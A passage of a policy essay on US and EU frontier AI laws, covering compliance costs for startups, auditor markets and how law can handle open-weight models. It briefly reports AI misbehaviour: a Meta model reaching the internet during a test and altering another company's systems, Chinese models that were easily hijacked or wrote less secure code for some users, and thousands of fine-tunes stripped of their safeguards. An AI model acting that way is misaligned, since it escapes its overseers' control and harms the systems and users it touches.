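Most startups that train their own models have no duties under the American laws and bills, because their training uses far less than 10^26 FLOP. A startup that crosses that threshold has lighter duties, a short release report and incident reports, until its revenue passes $500 million, or until it meets both federal tests if the FRONTIER Act becomes law. In Europe, a startup probably has some paperwork as soon as it sells a general-purpose model of even modest size, and systemic-risk duties once a model reaches about 10^25 FLOP.

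A model trained only on protein sequences or data from wearable devices would normally fall outside every one of these texts, whatever its size. The American texts all cover only "foundation models", which have broad training data and are meant for a wide range of tasks, and the EU's test depends on whether a model can generate language, images or video. This helps biology startups, but it also means that none of the laws addresses Newsom's worry about small, specialised models.

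On the most natural reading of the US laws, a startup that fine-tunes an existing model has no obligations. In Europe, it has no new ones unless it exceeds the one-third threshold. These rules exempt almost all legitimate businesses, but also anyone who strips out a model's safeguards, because doing so takes very little computation. The laws therefore depend on the original developer to anticipate that kind of modification.

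A startup that only builds on someone else's model is not a frontier developer. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) says this explicitly for companies in New York that only use, license, host or build applications on other people's models. The definitions in the other American texts lead to the same result because they all depend on training. Such a startup may even benefit from Europe's rules, which entitle it to documentation from its supplier unless it chooses an exempt open model.

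For an open-weight laboratory, size matters more than openness. None of the American texts bans the release of weights or makes an exception for it. They treat publication as one form of deployment, and they require developers to secure weights only while keeping them private. A small open laboratory below 10^26 FLOP has no duties under these texts, while a large one above that threshold must publish a framework and risk assessments, as a closed company would. Under the FRONTIER Act, releasing a previously closed model's weights could count as a "substantial modification", which would require a new report. If the developer were very large, outside assessors would also review its decision. New York's law fully exempts academic researchers at the state's accredited universities.

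### Could the thresholds come down?

Startup advocates can accept all this and still fear that a state office set up to supervise frontier developers will gradually extend its reach to smaller ones. They can quote SB 53's legislative findings, which state that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in future, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

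How easily this could happen depends on the text:

- California's legislature would have to pass a new law, since the Department of Technology can only advise.
- New York's new office can write rules and consider additional reporting or publication requirements. It could therefore increase what covered developers owe more easily than it could cover new ones, since the thresholds are in the statute.
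- The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise the thresholds but never lower them, and its preemption clause would keep states from adding similar duties of their own.
- The European Commission can amend the 10^25 threshold itself, subject to objection by the European Parliament or the member states, and can designate individual models below it.

Legislators have so far narrowed these rules, which doesn't support the fear that they will expand to cover smaller developers. Before New York's law took effect, the legislature removed the clause on distilled models, limited the heavier duties to companies with over $500 million in revenue, and cut the maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million. California's SB 1047 was similarly narrowed before the governor vetoed it. Developers have put more pressure on legislators than supporters of wider coverage have, though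 a serious incident at a small company could quickly reverse that.

A fixed threshold also reaches more companies over time. SB 1047's separate cost test would have limited this, but the current state laws have none. If the price of computation halved every two years, the $140 million training run would cost about $35 million after four years. If a developer increased its training computation fourfold each year, the rate a16z cited in 2024, it would go from a tenth of the threshold to above it in about 20 months. The $500 million revenue line would still exempt most of these companies from the heavier duties. The states don't adjust that figure for inflation, but inflation reduces its real value only slowly.

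The FRONTIER Act's one-way rule would reassure startups most, but if distillation eventually made small models as dangerous as today's largest ones, officials would have to wait for Congress before they could cover them. The bill requires officials to set thresholds that cover every developer whose activities present catastrophic risk, but doesn't let them lower the thresholds to do so. A fairer compromise might let officials lower the computation threshold based on published evidence, while leaving the revenue and spending thresholds to Congress. California's first official recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, and a proposal to lower the revenue threshold would be the best evidence yet that the startups are right to worry.

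## What compliance costs and whom it favours

Exempting small companies addresses only part of the startups' complaint. Companies growing fast enough to challenge incumbents eventually outgrow the exemption, and the law can then protect incumbents by slowing those challengers down.

### A fixed cost and a step

Suppose that complying with a frontier law costs $2 million a year, enough to pay five specialists $400,000 each. The table shows the burden this would place on four kinds of company. All the figures are illustrative.

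| Company | Yearly revenue | Yearly AI spending | $2 million as a share of revenue | $2 million as a share of AI spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small startup | $5 million | $10 million | 40% | 20% |
| Well-funded challenger | $17 million | $333 million | 12% | 0.6% |
| Company at the states' revenue line | $500 million | $1 billion | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Leading laboratory | $20 billion | $20 billion | 0.01% | 0.01% |

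None of the American texts covers the small startup. The challenger is almost exactly at the FRONTIER Act's threshold for a "large" developer. Its compliance costs are high relative to its revenue but low relative to its spending, which is the better comparison for a company funded by investors. Investors who have put in a billion dollars are unlikely to abandon the company over $2 million in compliance costs.

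An exemption spares developers below a revenue threshold, but those that cross it face a sudden increase in their obligations. Under the state laws, a frontier developer whose revenue rises from $499 million to $501 million takes on all the heavier duties at once. If it keeps 20 cents of profit from each extra dollar of sales, it needs another $10 million in sales to cover $2 million in compliance costs. A slow-growing company might delay crossing the threshold, but one doubling its revenue every year would add that $10 million in about ten days.

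For a company that grows large enough to be covered by the FRONTIER Act, the deadline would be the harder part of complying. The July text from the US House of Representatives would give existing large developers a year from enactment to publish a safety framework, register with the Commerce Department and hire an outside auditor. A company that became large later would have 90 days. The leading laboratories already have frameworks and people to run them, but a newcomer would have to build all this within the 90 days, and its auditor would start by checking compliance with a plan only weeks old. A longer grace period would make compliance easier, but it would reduce safety somewhat if the newcomer's models were already dangerous.

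### What the estimates measure

Most official estimates don't measure what a frontier developer would pay to comply. The California Legislature's fiscal analysis of SB 53 covers public spending. It lists "unknown but potentially significant" costs for the labour commissioner, who would enforce the whistleblower rules, and for the University of California, if it runs CalCompute, a public computing cluster.

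When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that meeting the requirements for a high-risk system, such as software that screens job applicants, would cost a business €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical system worth €170,000. Verifying compliance would add €3,000 to €7,500, bringing the total to between 5 and 9 percent of the system's value. A supporting study led by the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels research institute, found that companies without a quality management system would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and about €71,400 a year to maintain it.

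The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the proposal, used the same study to make a much more pessimistic forecast. In *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (2021), it said that a small business deploying a high-risk system could face costs of up to €400,000, and that the law would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. CEPS researchers objected that many companies already had a quality management system and that most AI systems wouldn't count as high-risk. Neither side's figures cover general-purpose models, because legislators added the rules for those later.

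The largest number in the American debate has a similar problem. CCIA, a technology trade group, claims that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue, which CCIA attributes to faster AI adoption.

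Claims about the cost of the frontier duties themselves conflict and include no figures. Senator Wiener's office says SB 53 codifies safety commitments that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already made, which suggests that it adds little to what they spend. a16z has said that transparency mandates cost startups a great deal. Both could be right, because a challenger has to pay for the whole framework, while Anthropic pays only for what the law requires beyond its existing practices. This gives incumbents an advantage, though a small one if compliance costs anywhere near $2 million.

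The newsletter amuse on X warns that rules based on what today's leading laboratories do could treat one laboratory's methods as the only responsible ones. A company with a different way of making models safe might then have to pay for the standard method as well as its own.

### What happened after the GDPR

The best evidence on how a technology law affects competition comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which took effect in May 2018. *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) compared venture deals in the EU and the United States between July 2017 and September 2018. Relative to American deals, the weekly number of EU deals fell by 17.6 percent after the law took effect, and the average amount raised in a deal fell by 39.6 percent. The youngest companies were affected most. But the study covered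 only about four months under the new law, so some investors may have been waiting to see how strictly regulators would enforce it.

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) examined 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. It found that GDPR drove out about a third of the available apps and the number of new ones fell by half. Losing an app nobody uses does little harm, but developers can't tell in advance which new apps will succeed, so fewer attempts eventually mean fewer successes. The researchers also used a model of the market to estimate that the law would reduce app use and consumer benefit by about a third in the long run. That estimate depends more on their assumptions than the app counts do.

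The third study, *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023), measured concentration directly. It followed more than 27,000 popular websites and the outside vendors that supplied them with advertising, audience measurement and similar tools. A week after the law took effect, the websites were using 15 percent fewer vendors for visitors from the EU. They dropped small vendors more readily than large ones, so concentration among vendors rose by 17 percent, and Google and Facebook gained share. The overall changes had faded by the end of 2018, but the effect lasted among advertising vendors, which regulators were watching most closely.

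All three results fit what startup advocates predict, but the GDPR had no exemption comparable to those in the frontier laws. A company with fewer than 250 employees could skip some record-keeping if it handled personal data only occasionally and at low risk. Otherwise, a two-person app studio had much the same duties as Google. The American frontier laws would not apply to that studio. The GDPR also restricted the use of personal data, which many apps and advertising companies relied on for income, whereas SB 53 mostly requires documents and reports. The one-third fall in apps is therefore not a reliable forecast for AI startups, though the GDPR is a somewhat better guide to the EU's AI Act, whose lightest duties begin at 10^23 FLOP.

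The finding about vendors may apply more widely, because it reflects customers' choices. Websites could still legally use a small vendor, but many seem to have felt safer with a big one. A bank choosing an AI supplier might likewise ask for an audit report, which an exempt startup wouldn't have. The startup might then have to buy an audit that no law required. Business customers already put similar pressure on small software companies over data security.

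### The capture charge

In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, made the best-known accusation of regulatory capture. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had just published an essay about his fear of the technology he was helping to build. Sacks responded on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He said the company was mainly responsible for a frenzy of state regulation that was damaging startups.

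Amodei replied a week later in a public statement that startups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense. He also pointed out that SB 53, which Anthropic had supported, exempted companies with revenue below $500 million.

This is a good answer about startups that buy Anthropic's models but a weaker one about laboratories that might sell competing models, because Anthropic would gain if a challenger took longer to reach the frontier. Hindustan Times' editorial *Don't close the doors on open-weight AI* makes this charge, arguing that Amodei's preferred remedies, including mandatory safety testing, favour whoever already owns the computing power.

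The argument is strongest on distillation, which gives a laboratory with little computing power a cheap way to catch up. Testing seems to cost too little to keep out anyone who can afford to train a frontier model, unless it also causes long delays. The newspaper also criticises OpenAI, which signed the open-weights letter defending distillation after accusing the Chinese company DeepSeek of distilling OpenAI's own models.

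By 2026 other large laboratories supported audits too. amuse on X cites a 15 September Washington Examiner report that OpenAI's lobbyists were backing provisions of the FRONTIER Act. On 14 September, Vice President Vance said he was uneasy that frontier companies were the ones asking for rules. Chris Lehane of OpenAI had argued that a federal framework should target a handful of well-resourced laboratories and "reduce, not increase, the concentration of power".

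A company may support a rule because it fears the danger, because the rule would hurt its rivals more, or because it wants to avoid a worse rule. Google, Meta and OpenAI all opposed SB 1047 in 2024, which doesn't fit the simplest theory of capture, that the biggest companies always want costly rules. OpenAI lobbied for the FRONTIER Act in 2026, and one possible motive is that the bill would also have displaced some state laws.

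Representative Trahan's rewrite of the bill is a test of that motive. Broadband Breakfast reports that, according to the summary she released on 19 November, state laws more protective than the federal one would remain in force. Escaping state law can't be OpenAI's main reason for supporting the bill if it continues to back the audits, but it was probably a large part of the bill's appeal if that support fades.

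A provision that raised a challenger's costs without reducing any danger would be better evidence of regulatory capture than a company's motives. The FRONTIER Act's 90-day deadline comes fairly close, though it could easily be the result of haste.

### Whether auditors could become a bottleneck

amuse on X compares the FRONTIER Act's market for licensed assessors to a city where only three firms may inspect bridges and every appointment takes nine months. The shortage then works like a ban.

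Medical device manufacturers in Europe faced something similar under a 2017 regulation that required them to get new certificates from approved inspectors, known as notified bodies. By October 2022, these inspectors had received 8,120 applications and issued 1,990 certificates, according to the European Commission. The EU postponed its deadlines, to as late as the end of 2028, so that existing devices could stay on the market.

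The FRONTIER Act would give licensed assessors far fewer companies to assess than a June draft would have. The draft, summarised by the Office of Rep. Trahan, would have made every large developer hire a licensed assessor, but the July bill requires this only of very large developers. Other large developers may use any competent auditor with relevant experience, as long as neither has a financial interest in the other. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes Representative Scott Franklin, a Republican co-sponsor, as saying that the bill focuses on a "handful of companies". If six companies counted as very large developers, the minimum of one assessment every six months would mean 12 reports a year.

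Under the July bill, a slow assessor also couldn't delay a product as a notified body can, because a developer doesn't need the assessor's approval to release a model. The assessor sends the developer and the government, at the same time, a report that identifies any weaknesses and recommends corrections. The developer then has 14 days to say what it will do. The report largely answers the worry, raised in the newsletter, that a developer might fail an assessment and never learn why.

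The bill's timing is a bigger problem. Existing very large developers would have to hire an assessor within one year of the Commerce Department licensing the first organisation "with capacity to accept an engagement". The year would therefore begin for all of them even if that organisation could take only one client. The section makes no exception for a developer that can't find an assessor, and a violation could cost up to $1 million a day. Congress could fix this by starting the one-year period only once licensed organisations had enough capacity for every developer that needed an assessor.

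Demand for auditors may also grow. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan's rewrite adds audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, and Illinois will require audits from 2028. These audits need people who know how to test frontier models, and many of those people work for the companies they would be auditing. The bill's independence rules are sensible, but they reduce the number of eligible auditors.

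Other provisions should help new assessors enter the market. An assessor may subcontract specialised parts of the work, so a small group of biologists could contribute without assessing everything. Licensed assessors would also have immunity from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except where their wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Without that protection, few organisations could get insurance for the work. The immunity would also remove one reason to be careful, so the main penalty for bad work would be losing the licence. The Commerce Department would have to revoke it if models the assessor had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the assessor had warned of the problem and the developer had ignored its advice.

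Fathom (2026), a non-profit that developed this approach to regulation, expects competing assessors to keep improving their methods. But each developer would choose and pay its own assessor, so competition might also reward leniency. amuse on X suggests testing the assessors regularly to guard against this. It also suggests publishing assessors' waiting times and letting developers take valid evidence from one assessor to another, so they can switch without repeating a year's work.

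The bill would also require the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on the number of licensed assessors, their capacity and the barriers to entry. The first report would be due within a year of enactment, and no developer would need an assessor until at least a year after the first licence. Congress would therefore have some time to act on it, contrary to the newsletter's complaint that the reporting, though useful, would come late. But a report written that early might cover few assessors.

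### The price of chips and data

The cost of training is a more obvious reason than safety law for why so few companies build frontier models. A small group of companies had already led the field for years when SB 53 took effect in January 2026, so safety law can't explain why there are so few. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, found that the cost of the most expensive training runs had grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year since 2016. A run that crosses the American threshold costs at least about $140 million. At that growth rate, a company that spent $140 million on a run one year would need $336 million to keep pace the next. The $196 million increase is 98 times the illustrative compliance bill of $2 million.

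Data is expensive too. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 that OpenAI's licensing deal with News Corp, the newspaper's owner, could be worth more than $250 million over five years. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. That settlement shows that law can make entering the market considerably more expensive, but it arose from copyright law, and the amount was 750 times the illustrative annual safety cost. Established companies can also learn from millions of users' conversations, which a newcomer doesn't have.

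A fixed legal cost matters more to companies that don't train a large model from scratch, because open weights and distillation let a small laboratory get within months of the frontier for much less money. If a good distilled model cost $2 million to train, a compliance bill of the same size would double the cost of offering it for a year. The present thresholds exempt such a model, so startup advocates have more reason to fear lower thresholds than the current duties. Distillation is also one of the best safety arguments for lowering the thresholds, which adds to that concern.

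If legislators want more competition at the frontier, making computing cheaper would probably help more than reducing paperwork. SB 53 takes a small step in this direction with its plan for CalCompute, but how much that would help a small laboratory depends on funding California hasn't yet promised.

### What the first years of SB 53 could show

The most useful evidence would be what companies spend on compliance. Large developers could tell the state how many people work on it, what they pay outside lawyers and auditors, and how much of the work they were already doing before 2026. Data from newly covered companies would be the most informative, because they have to set up their whole compliance program at once. If such a company spent less than 1 percent of its AI budget on compliance, the fixed-cost argument against SB 53 would be weak, but if it spent 10 percent, legislators would have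 good reason to raise the revenue threshold or phase in the duties.

Researchers could also look for signs that companies are staying just below the law's thresholds to avoid it. When a tax starts at a certain income, economists often find unusually many people with incomes just below it. A cluster of models trained with around 9 × 10^25 FLOP, and a gap just above 10^26, would be similar evidence, particularly if there was no such cluster before 2026. The $500 million revenue threshold is less useful here because too few frontier developers are likely to earn close to that amount for a pattern to appear.

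The effect on new companies will be harder to measure. Studies of the GDPR could use the United States for comparison, but SB 53 covers nearly every American frontier developer, and Chinese companies differ in too many other ways to serve as a comparison. Illinois may provide a better test in 2028, when its audits begin and researchers can compare the same companies' costs before and after.

A fall in the number of new frontier laboratories would be weak evidence that compliance costs deter startups, because rising chip prices could also cause it. Researchers would need to compare companies about to cross the compute threshold with slightly smaller ones that plan to stay below it. If investors pulled back from both groups, the cost of computing would be the more likely cause. If they pulled back only from companies about to cross, and named compliance as a reason, the startups' case would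 be much stronger.

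## What law can do about a model anyone can download

No American frontier law stops a developer from publishing a model's weights. A legislature can try to limit the danger before publication, while the developer still controls every copy, or afterwards, when it must regulate everyone who distributes or uses the model. The law can do more before publication, but only with developers within its reach, and most of the best open models now come from China.

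### The July alarm over Kimi K3

Moonshot's Kimi K3, launched in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters and drew attention for strong performance at a low price, according to Singh's *Why Moonshot AI's launch has put Chinese startups in US crosshairs*. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, soon accused Moonshot of distilling American models on a large scale and hiding it. He also claimed the company had obtained servers with Nvidia's latest chips and had additional computing power in Thailand. The Commerce Department began investigating whether Chinese companies had acquired restricted chips through unofficial channels.

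Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions. On 21 July he said Chinese models should meet the same standards as American ones. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) pointed out, however, that the United States didn't yet have detailed safety standards for its own models.

Officials had been considering curbs on Chinese models since 2025. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs blocking US access to Chinese AI models* relays an Axios report that one option was to put Chinese laboratories on the Entity List, a trade blacklist. Another was to order American companies that host Chinese models to guarantee the models' security and accept legal responsibility for failures. Advisers who favoured light regulation had blocked earlier plans, but several had since left. The New York Times reported that officials also discussed barring American cloud companies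 from doing business with the Chinese developers, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*.

Startups and the large companies behind the open-weights letter of 24 July protested against a ban. Three days later Amodei, who had not signed the letter, explained in a post for Anthropic why he also opposed one. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has and use it for conquest or repression. Such a government could train its most dangerous model in secret, so it hardly matters whether American businesses use the models it publishes. He also fears cyberattacks, biological attacks and misaligned models. He wrote that open weights may make these more likely, but that the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

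This is a good argument against a ban on business use. Amodei asked instead for tighter control of chips, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

The Decoder reports that the administration backed away from a ban and turned to making American models more competitive. On 4 August the administration showed leading AI companies a voluntary testing framework that covers only closed American models with the most advanced hacking capabilities. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported that open models might have to take part later if their capabilities increased sharply. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the government had not blacklisted any Chinese developer over distillation or issued a general policy on it.

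In November the US government restricted remote access to advanced American chips. Reuters also reported that officials were considering a milder measure that would require companies such as Airbnb to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models (Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*). Two House committee chairmen are investigating companies that use these models. In September, Reuters found that a federal website was also using one, from Alibaba.

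### Tests and staged release

A mandatory test before release could reduce every kind of catastrophic risk, because the developer would get the result while it could still withhold the model. Amodei would exempt less capable models, including those from startups and universities, so most open developers would not be affected. The others would have to delay release and might be refused permission.

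A developer's plan to publish a powerful model is little reason to exempt it from testing. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, gives the example of Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model that reached the internet during a cybersecurity test and altered another company's systems. In August, Meta was planning to publish the weights of the next version, 1.2. The White House framework would apparently have exempted that version, although Meta could not recall the weights once they were published.

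MacCarthy argues that testing must come with a ban on models that fail, since otherwise developers could ignore the results. Jurisdiction is a harder problem, because an American agency can order Meta to delay a release but has no such power over Moonshot, a Chinese company. Amodei concedes that testing would have to be global to work, and that even the Chinese Communist Party would have to take part. He thinks limited cooperation against biological weapons may be possible because it is in China's interest too.

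Under staged release, a developer might first offer a model through its own servers, then give vetted researchers deeper access, and publish the weights only if nothing serious went wrong. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) rejects a simple choice between open and closed models. According to the Centre for Future Generations' summary, also titled *Beyond the binary*, the proposal would allow developers to share more capable models under the right conditions, but restrict access where there was a credible threat of misuse.

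Developers could then find problems while they could still fix them, and defenders would get a head start. But a small laboratory would have to pay for servers during the closed stage, and its users would have to wait for a model they could own. Researchers' access also has to be secure. thezvi suggests letting them study a model's internal workings without posting the weights online, and warns against repeating what happened with Meta's first Llama model, whose weights leaked after Meta gave researchers download links.

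### Websites, clouds and customers

Once a model is public, a law can still make it harder to find and run. Casper (2025), in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, counted about 7,000 models on Hugging Face that people had explicitly fine-tuned to remove their safeguards, and users can find them by searching for words such as "uncensored". A law could require Hugging Face to remove the dangerous ones, or any model that had failed a safety test. A clear rule would put little burden on the original developers. If hosts were liable for anything a model might do, they would probably remove many harmless models too.

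MacCarthy rejects the common claim that such a ban would be pointless. He says most people get weights from a few big sites or run them on American clouds, and the law can reach both. He compares dangerous models to guns and child abuse images, which governments outlaw even though some criminals still get them.

The size of the best models would make a takedown more effective. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, Kimi K3 would take up about 1.4 terabytes, which would fill the memory of 18 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Few people own such a machine, so most would have to rent one. But an attacker could rent one abroad, and smaller models keep improving. A takedown would probably stop many casual offenders but few states or organised gangs, so it would be more useful against a lone amateur seeking help with a pathogen than against a professional hacking group.

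A ban on business use addresses a different danger, that a foreign model has hidden flaws or that American companies come to depend on it. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* cites tests in which Chinese models were much easier to hijack than American ones, and several wrote less secure code depending on who the user was. These results are a reason to keep such models out of sensitive government systems and perhaps power grids, but a weak reason to stop a startup from using them to summarise documents. A ban would deprive startups of cheap models and Chinese developers of customers. People outside the United States could keep using the models, as *Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI* (2026) points out.

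Officials can discourage the use of a downloadable model without banning it. Dean Ball, who now works for OpenAI, predicted that the government would create just enough regulatory risk to make heavily regulated companies avoid Chinese models. He warned against scaring the big cloud companies, because that would drive startups to "sketchier providers" (The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models*). Disclosure would be less burdensome than a ban and give customers useful information, but it would do nothing about misuse.

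### Sanctions and export controls

Sanctions would punish a foreign developer for stealing technology or breaking chip rules. Singh describes the Entity List as a bar on buying advanced American technology, so listing a developer would make its next model harder to train. Hindustan Times says American companies would probably also need a licence to use a listed developer's technology, but it isn't clear that this requirement would cover free weights already on a public website. Sanctions can't undo a release, and they may make a Chinese company less willing to cooperate with American testers. An American startup that had built its product on the company's model might have to replace the model.

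An export control on weights would require a licence to send them abroad. Since people anywhere can download a public file, the developer would have to check who each user was. Just Security argues that this would destroy the core of open access and do little about misuse at home. It would also burden American developers but not Chinese ones. The Biden administration's January 2025 rule controlled some closed weights but exempted published ones, according to *The open weight paradox*. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints.

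Chips are the most promising chokepoint because, unlike models, they can't be downloaded. Amodei argues that China makes too few advanced chips to overtake the United States without American ones. Chip controls place no direct burden on American open developers. They could slow the development of the most capable foreign models, including any that China keeps secret, but they do nothing about models already published.

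The controls also have gaps. The Associated Press's *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access to American AI* (2026) describes Chinese companies renting advanced chips in Southeast Asian data centres, the kind of access that the November rules restrict. Critics add that cutting off sales mainly helps China's own chip industry grow (The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open weight risk stance*). Kimi K3 also raises doubts about the policy, because Moonshot either got around the controls, as Kratsios says, or built a strong model without breaking them.

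### Action against distillation

Amodei says distillation can bring Chinese models to within a few months of the American frontier, though not past it. Stopping distillation would give defenders more time before each dangerous ability appeared in an open model.

Closed developers can do some of this themselves. Zhou reports that in October Anthropic stopped users from editing earlier turns in a conversation, which makes it harder to extract the model's reasoning. The law could add penalties for companies that harvest answers on an industrial scale.

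A law against distillation, or training one model on another's output, could endanger open developers if it defines the offence too broadly. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer calls Chinese distillation intellectual property theft. Advocates told Axios that this approach could in practice restrict open models whose developers had not copied anyone. The web contains so much AI-written text that a laboratory might struggle to prove that none of its training data came from a rival's model. A rule against fake accounts and mass extraction would be safer for honest developers than a rule against learning from another model's output.

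Penalties that applied to anyone using a model's weights would also affect American companies that build on them. The coding company Cursor, for example, built its Composer 2 model on a version of Kimi.

The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models*, finds the complaint hard to understand coming from an industry that authors have sued for training on allegedly pirated books. The charge of inconsistency is fair, but it doesn't affect whether slower copying would give defenders more time.

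### Paying for safer open models

Governments could also try to replace the riskiest open models with better ones. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, proposes an advance market commitment, in which the government would publish performance and safety criteria and promise to pay any American developer whose open model met them. He thinks this would take tens of billions of dollars. He also proposes that federal agencies prefer secure American open models for some work, and that closed laboratories sell open laboratories the right to distil their models.

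The Manhattan Institute suggests a trade that would need less public money. Leading laboratories would get the protection from antitrust law that they want so that they can cooperate on security. In return, they would publish capable open models on a predictable schedule, once each model had passed an independent risk evaluation.

Either plan would help open developers and give businesses worried about Chinese software an alternative. The plans would do less against deliberate misuse, because an attacker can choose the least safe model available. thezvi fears that public money would reduce safety by speeding up open releases. Hedlin answers that the money would buy better safeguards, which other countries could copy. For that to work, someone would have to invent safeguards that last much longer than today's.

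### Does a neutral test become a ban?

If a closed model and an open one are equally good at breaking into hospital computers, a test that counts only lasting protections may still pass the closed model and fail the open one. The test applies the same standard to both, but only the closed model's developer keeps control of the model after release.

The AI Kill Switch Act's shutdown duty covers only models that companies host, so it leaves out published weights. If Congress extended the duty to every copy of a model, no developer of an open model could comply.

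thezvi argues that no bill can both let people publish any open model they like, whatever the government learns about it, and deal with catastrophic risk. This is sound as far as it goes. If some model would make a catastrophe likely once everyone had it, a law that always allowed its release couldn't prevent that catastrophe. But the argument doesn't show how capable a model would have to be, or that any model is there yet.

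Anthropic's position leads to a similar result. Amodei says testing should show whether open models are riskier and whether developers can reduce the risk, and he correctly says he has never asked for a ban on open weights as a category. But he calls them a public good only when they lack dangerous capabilities, and since June he has wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models. Astral Codex Ten calls his July statement ambiguous, because the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. Unless safeguards improve, his tests would probably prevent the open release of the models that are best at hacking.

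Biology leaves open developers more room. A developer could pass by filtering dangerous knowledge out of the training data, and Amodei also points to research on modular training, which might keep such knowledge in a separable part of the model. Because filtering is less promising for hacking, a neutral test could work as a ban on the strongest open coding models while still letting through a carefully filtered model with broad scientific knowledge. (Whether the First Amendment would allow even this is a separate question.)

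### Testing what an attacker would build

One way to keep the test fair is to measure each model after modifying it the way an attacker could, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. An open model would pass if it stayed harmless after hostile training, so refusals alone would not be enough. MacCarthy is less troubled by removable safeguards, and says people can also strip them from closed models through fine-tuning or distillation. That is partly true, but the developer of a closed model can inspect a customer's fine-tuning job or refuse it.

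The law would have to set the attacker's budget for the test. A budget of $1,000 might cover removing the model's refusals and little else, while $10 million could pay for extensive new training in biology. Too low a budget could let a dangerous model through, but a high one could make the test too expensive for a small laboratory unless the government ran it.

### Waiting for defenders

A law could also delay an open release until defenders had used a similar closed model to repair their systems. thezvi sees three possibilities once open models match Claude Mythos. Defenders could fix enough flaws in time, they could suffer the attacks, or the open models could be made safe, which he considers impossible. A delay would make the first more likely.

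A delay before release would need a fixed end. Hospitals will always have some unpatched computers, so a release that had to wait until everyone was ready might never happen. In biology, Amodei expects building defences to take several years even in the best case, and a delay that long would be close to a ban.

A Chinese developer might also publish an equally capable model during the wait. Congress could end the delay automatically if that happened, so the rule wouldn't hold Americans back without any benefit. But the least careful developer in the world would then decide when everyone else could publish.

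### Accepting the risk

Some people would rather accept the danger because they doubt an American law can prevent it. Another essay in Just Security argues that shutting down American open development probably wouldn't slow China and would push the rest of the world towards Chinese models.

Astral Codex Ten would wait to campaign for a ban on open weights, but for a different reason. The post argues that governments resist paying to prevent a disaster but react strongly after a small one. AI would presumably double the deadliness of bioterrorism before it multiplied it a thousandfold, so a small attack would come first and governments would then ban open weights. People who had campaigned earlier would have wasted their political influence. The main weakness, which the post admits, is that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI improves so fast, that nobody may attempt an attack between the time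 AI can help a little and the time it can help cause a catastrophe. By the time of a first attack, the weights would also be on many computers, and a ban couldn't remove them.

*When is it important that open weight models aren't released* gives a rough guess that publishing models able to help amateurs significantly would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation. Even so, the essay says that open weights could reduce the larger risk of an AI takeover by helping safety researchers and making the public more aware of AI. At $10 million a life, the expected loss would be $1 trillion a year, so a reader would have to be very confident in those benefits to accept it. Both the death estimate and the claimed benefits are one person's judgement.

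In *An open letter to Dario*, Gold (2026) would go further and require companies to publish the weights of every model they offer to the public. He argues that other rules end in regulatory capture, but that this one would slow frontier development. It might do so by making expensive models less profitable, but it would also remove developers' control over the most dangerous models on sale.

The argument from foreign releases depends on what China does. MacCarthy would make passing the tests a condition of selling any model in the United States, which would give Chinese developers a reason to take part and American negotiators something to offer. Hedlin thinks an agreement would be easier if both countries had strong open models for it to cover. If Beijing required similar tests, American developers would no longer be waiting while Chinese developers published. If it refused, an American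 test could still protect people from American models, but it would improve safety less while burdening open developers just as much.

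## What the First Amendment allows

The First Amendment forbids the government to abridge the freedom of speech. It limits Congress and the states but not private companies, so a developer that trains its model to refuse a question violates nobody's constitutional rights. A law that required the refusal might. A court would first decide whether the law regulates speech at all. If it does, the court would choose how good the government's reasons have to be, and that choice often decides the case. The main tests, from hardest to easiest for the government, are these:

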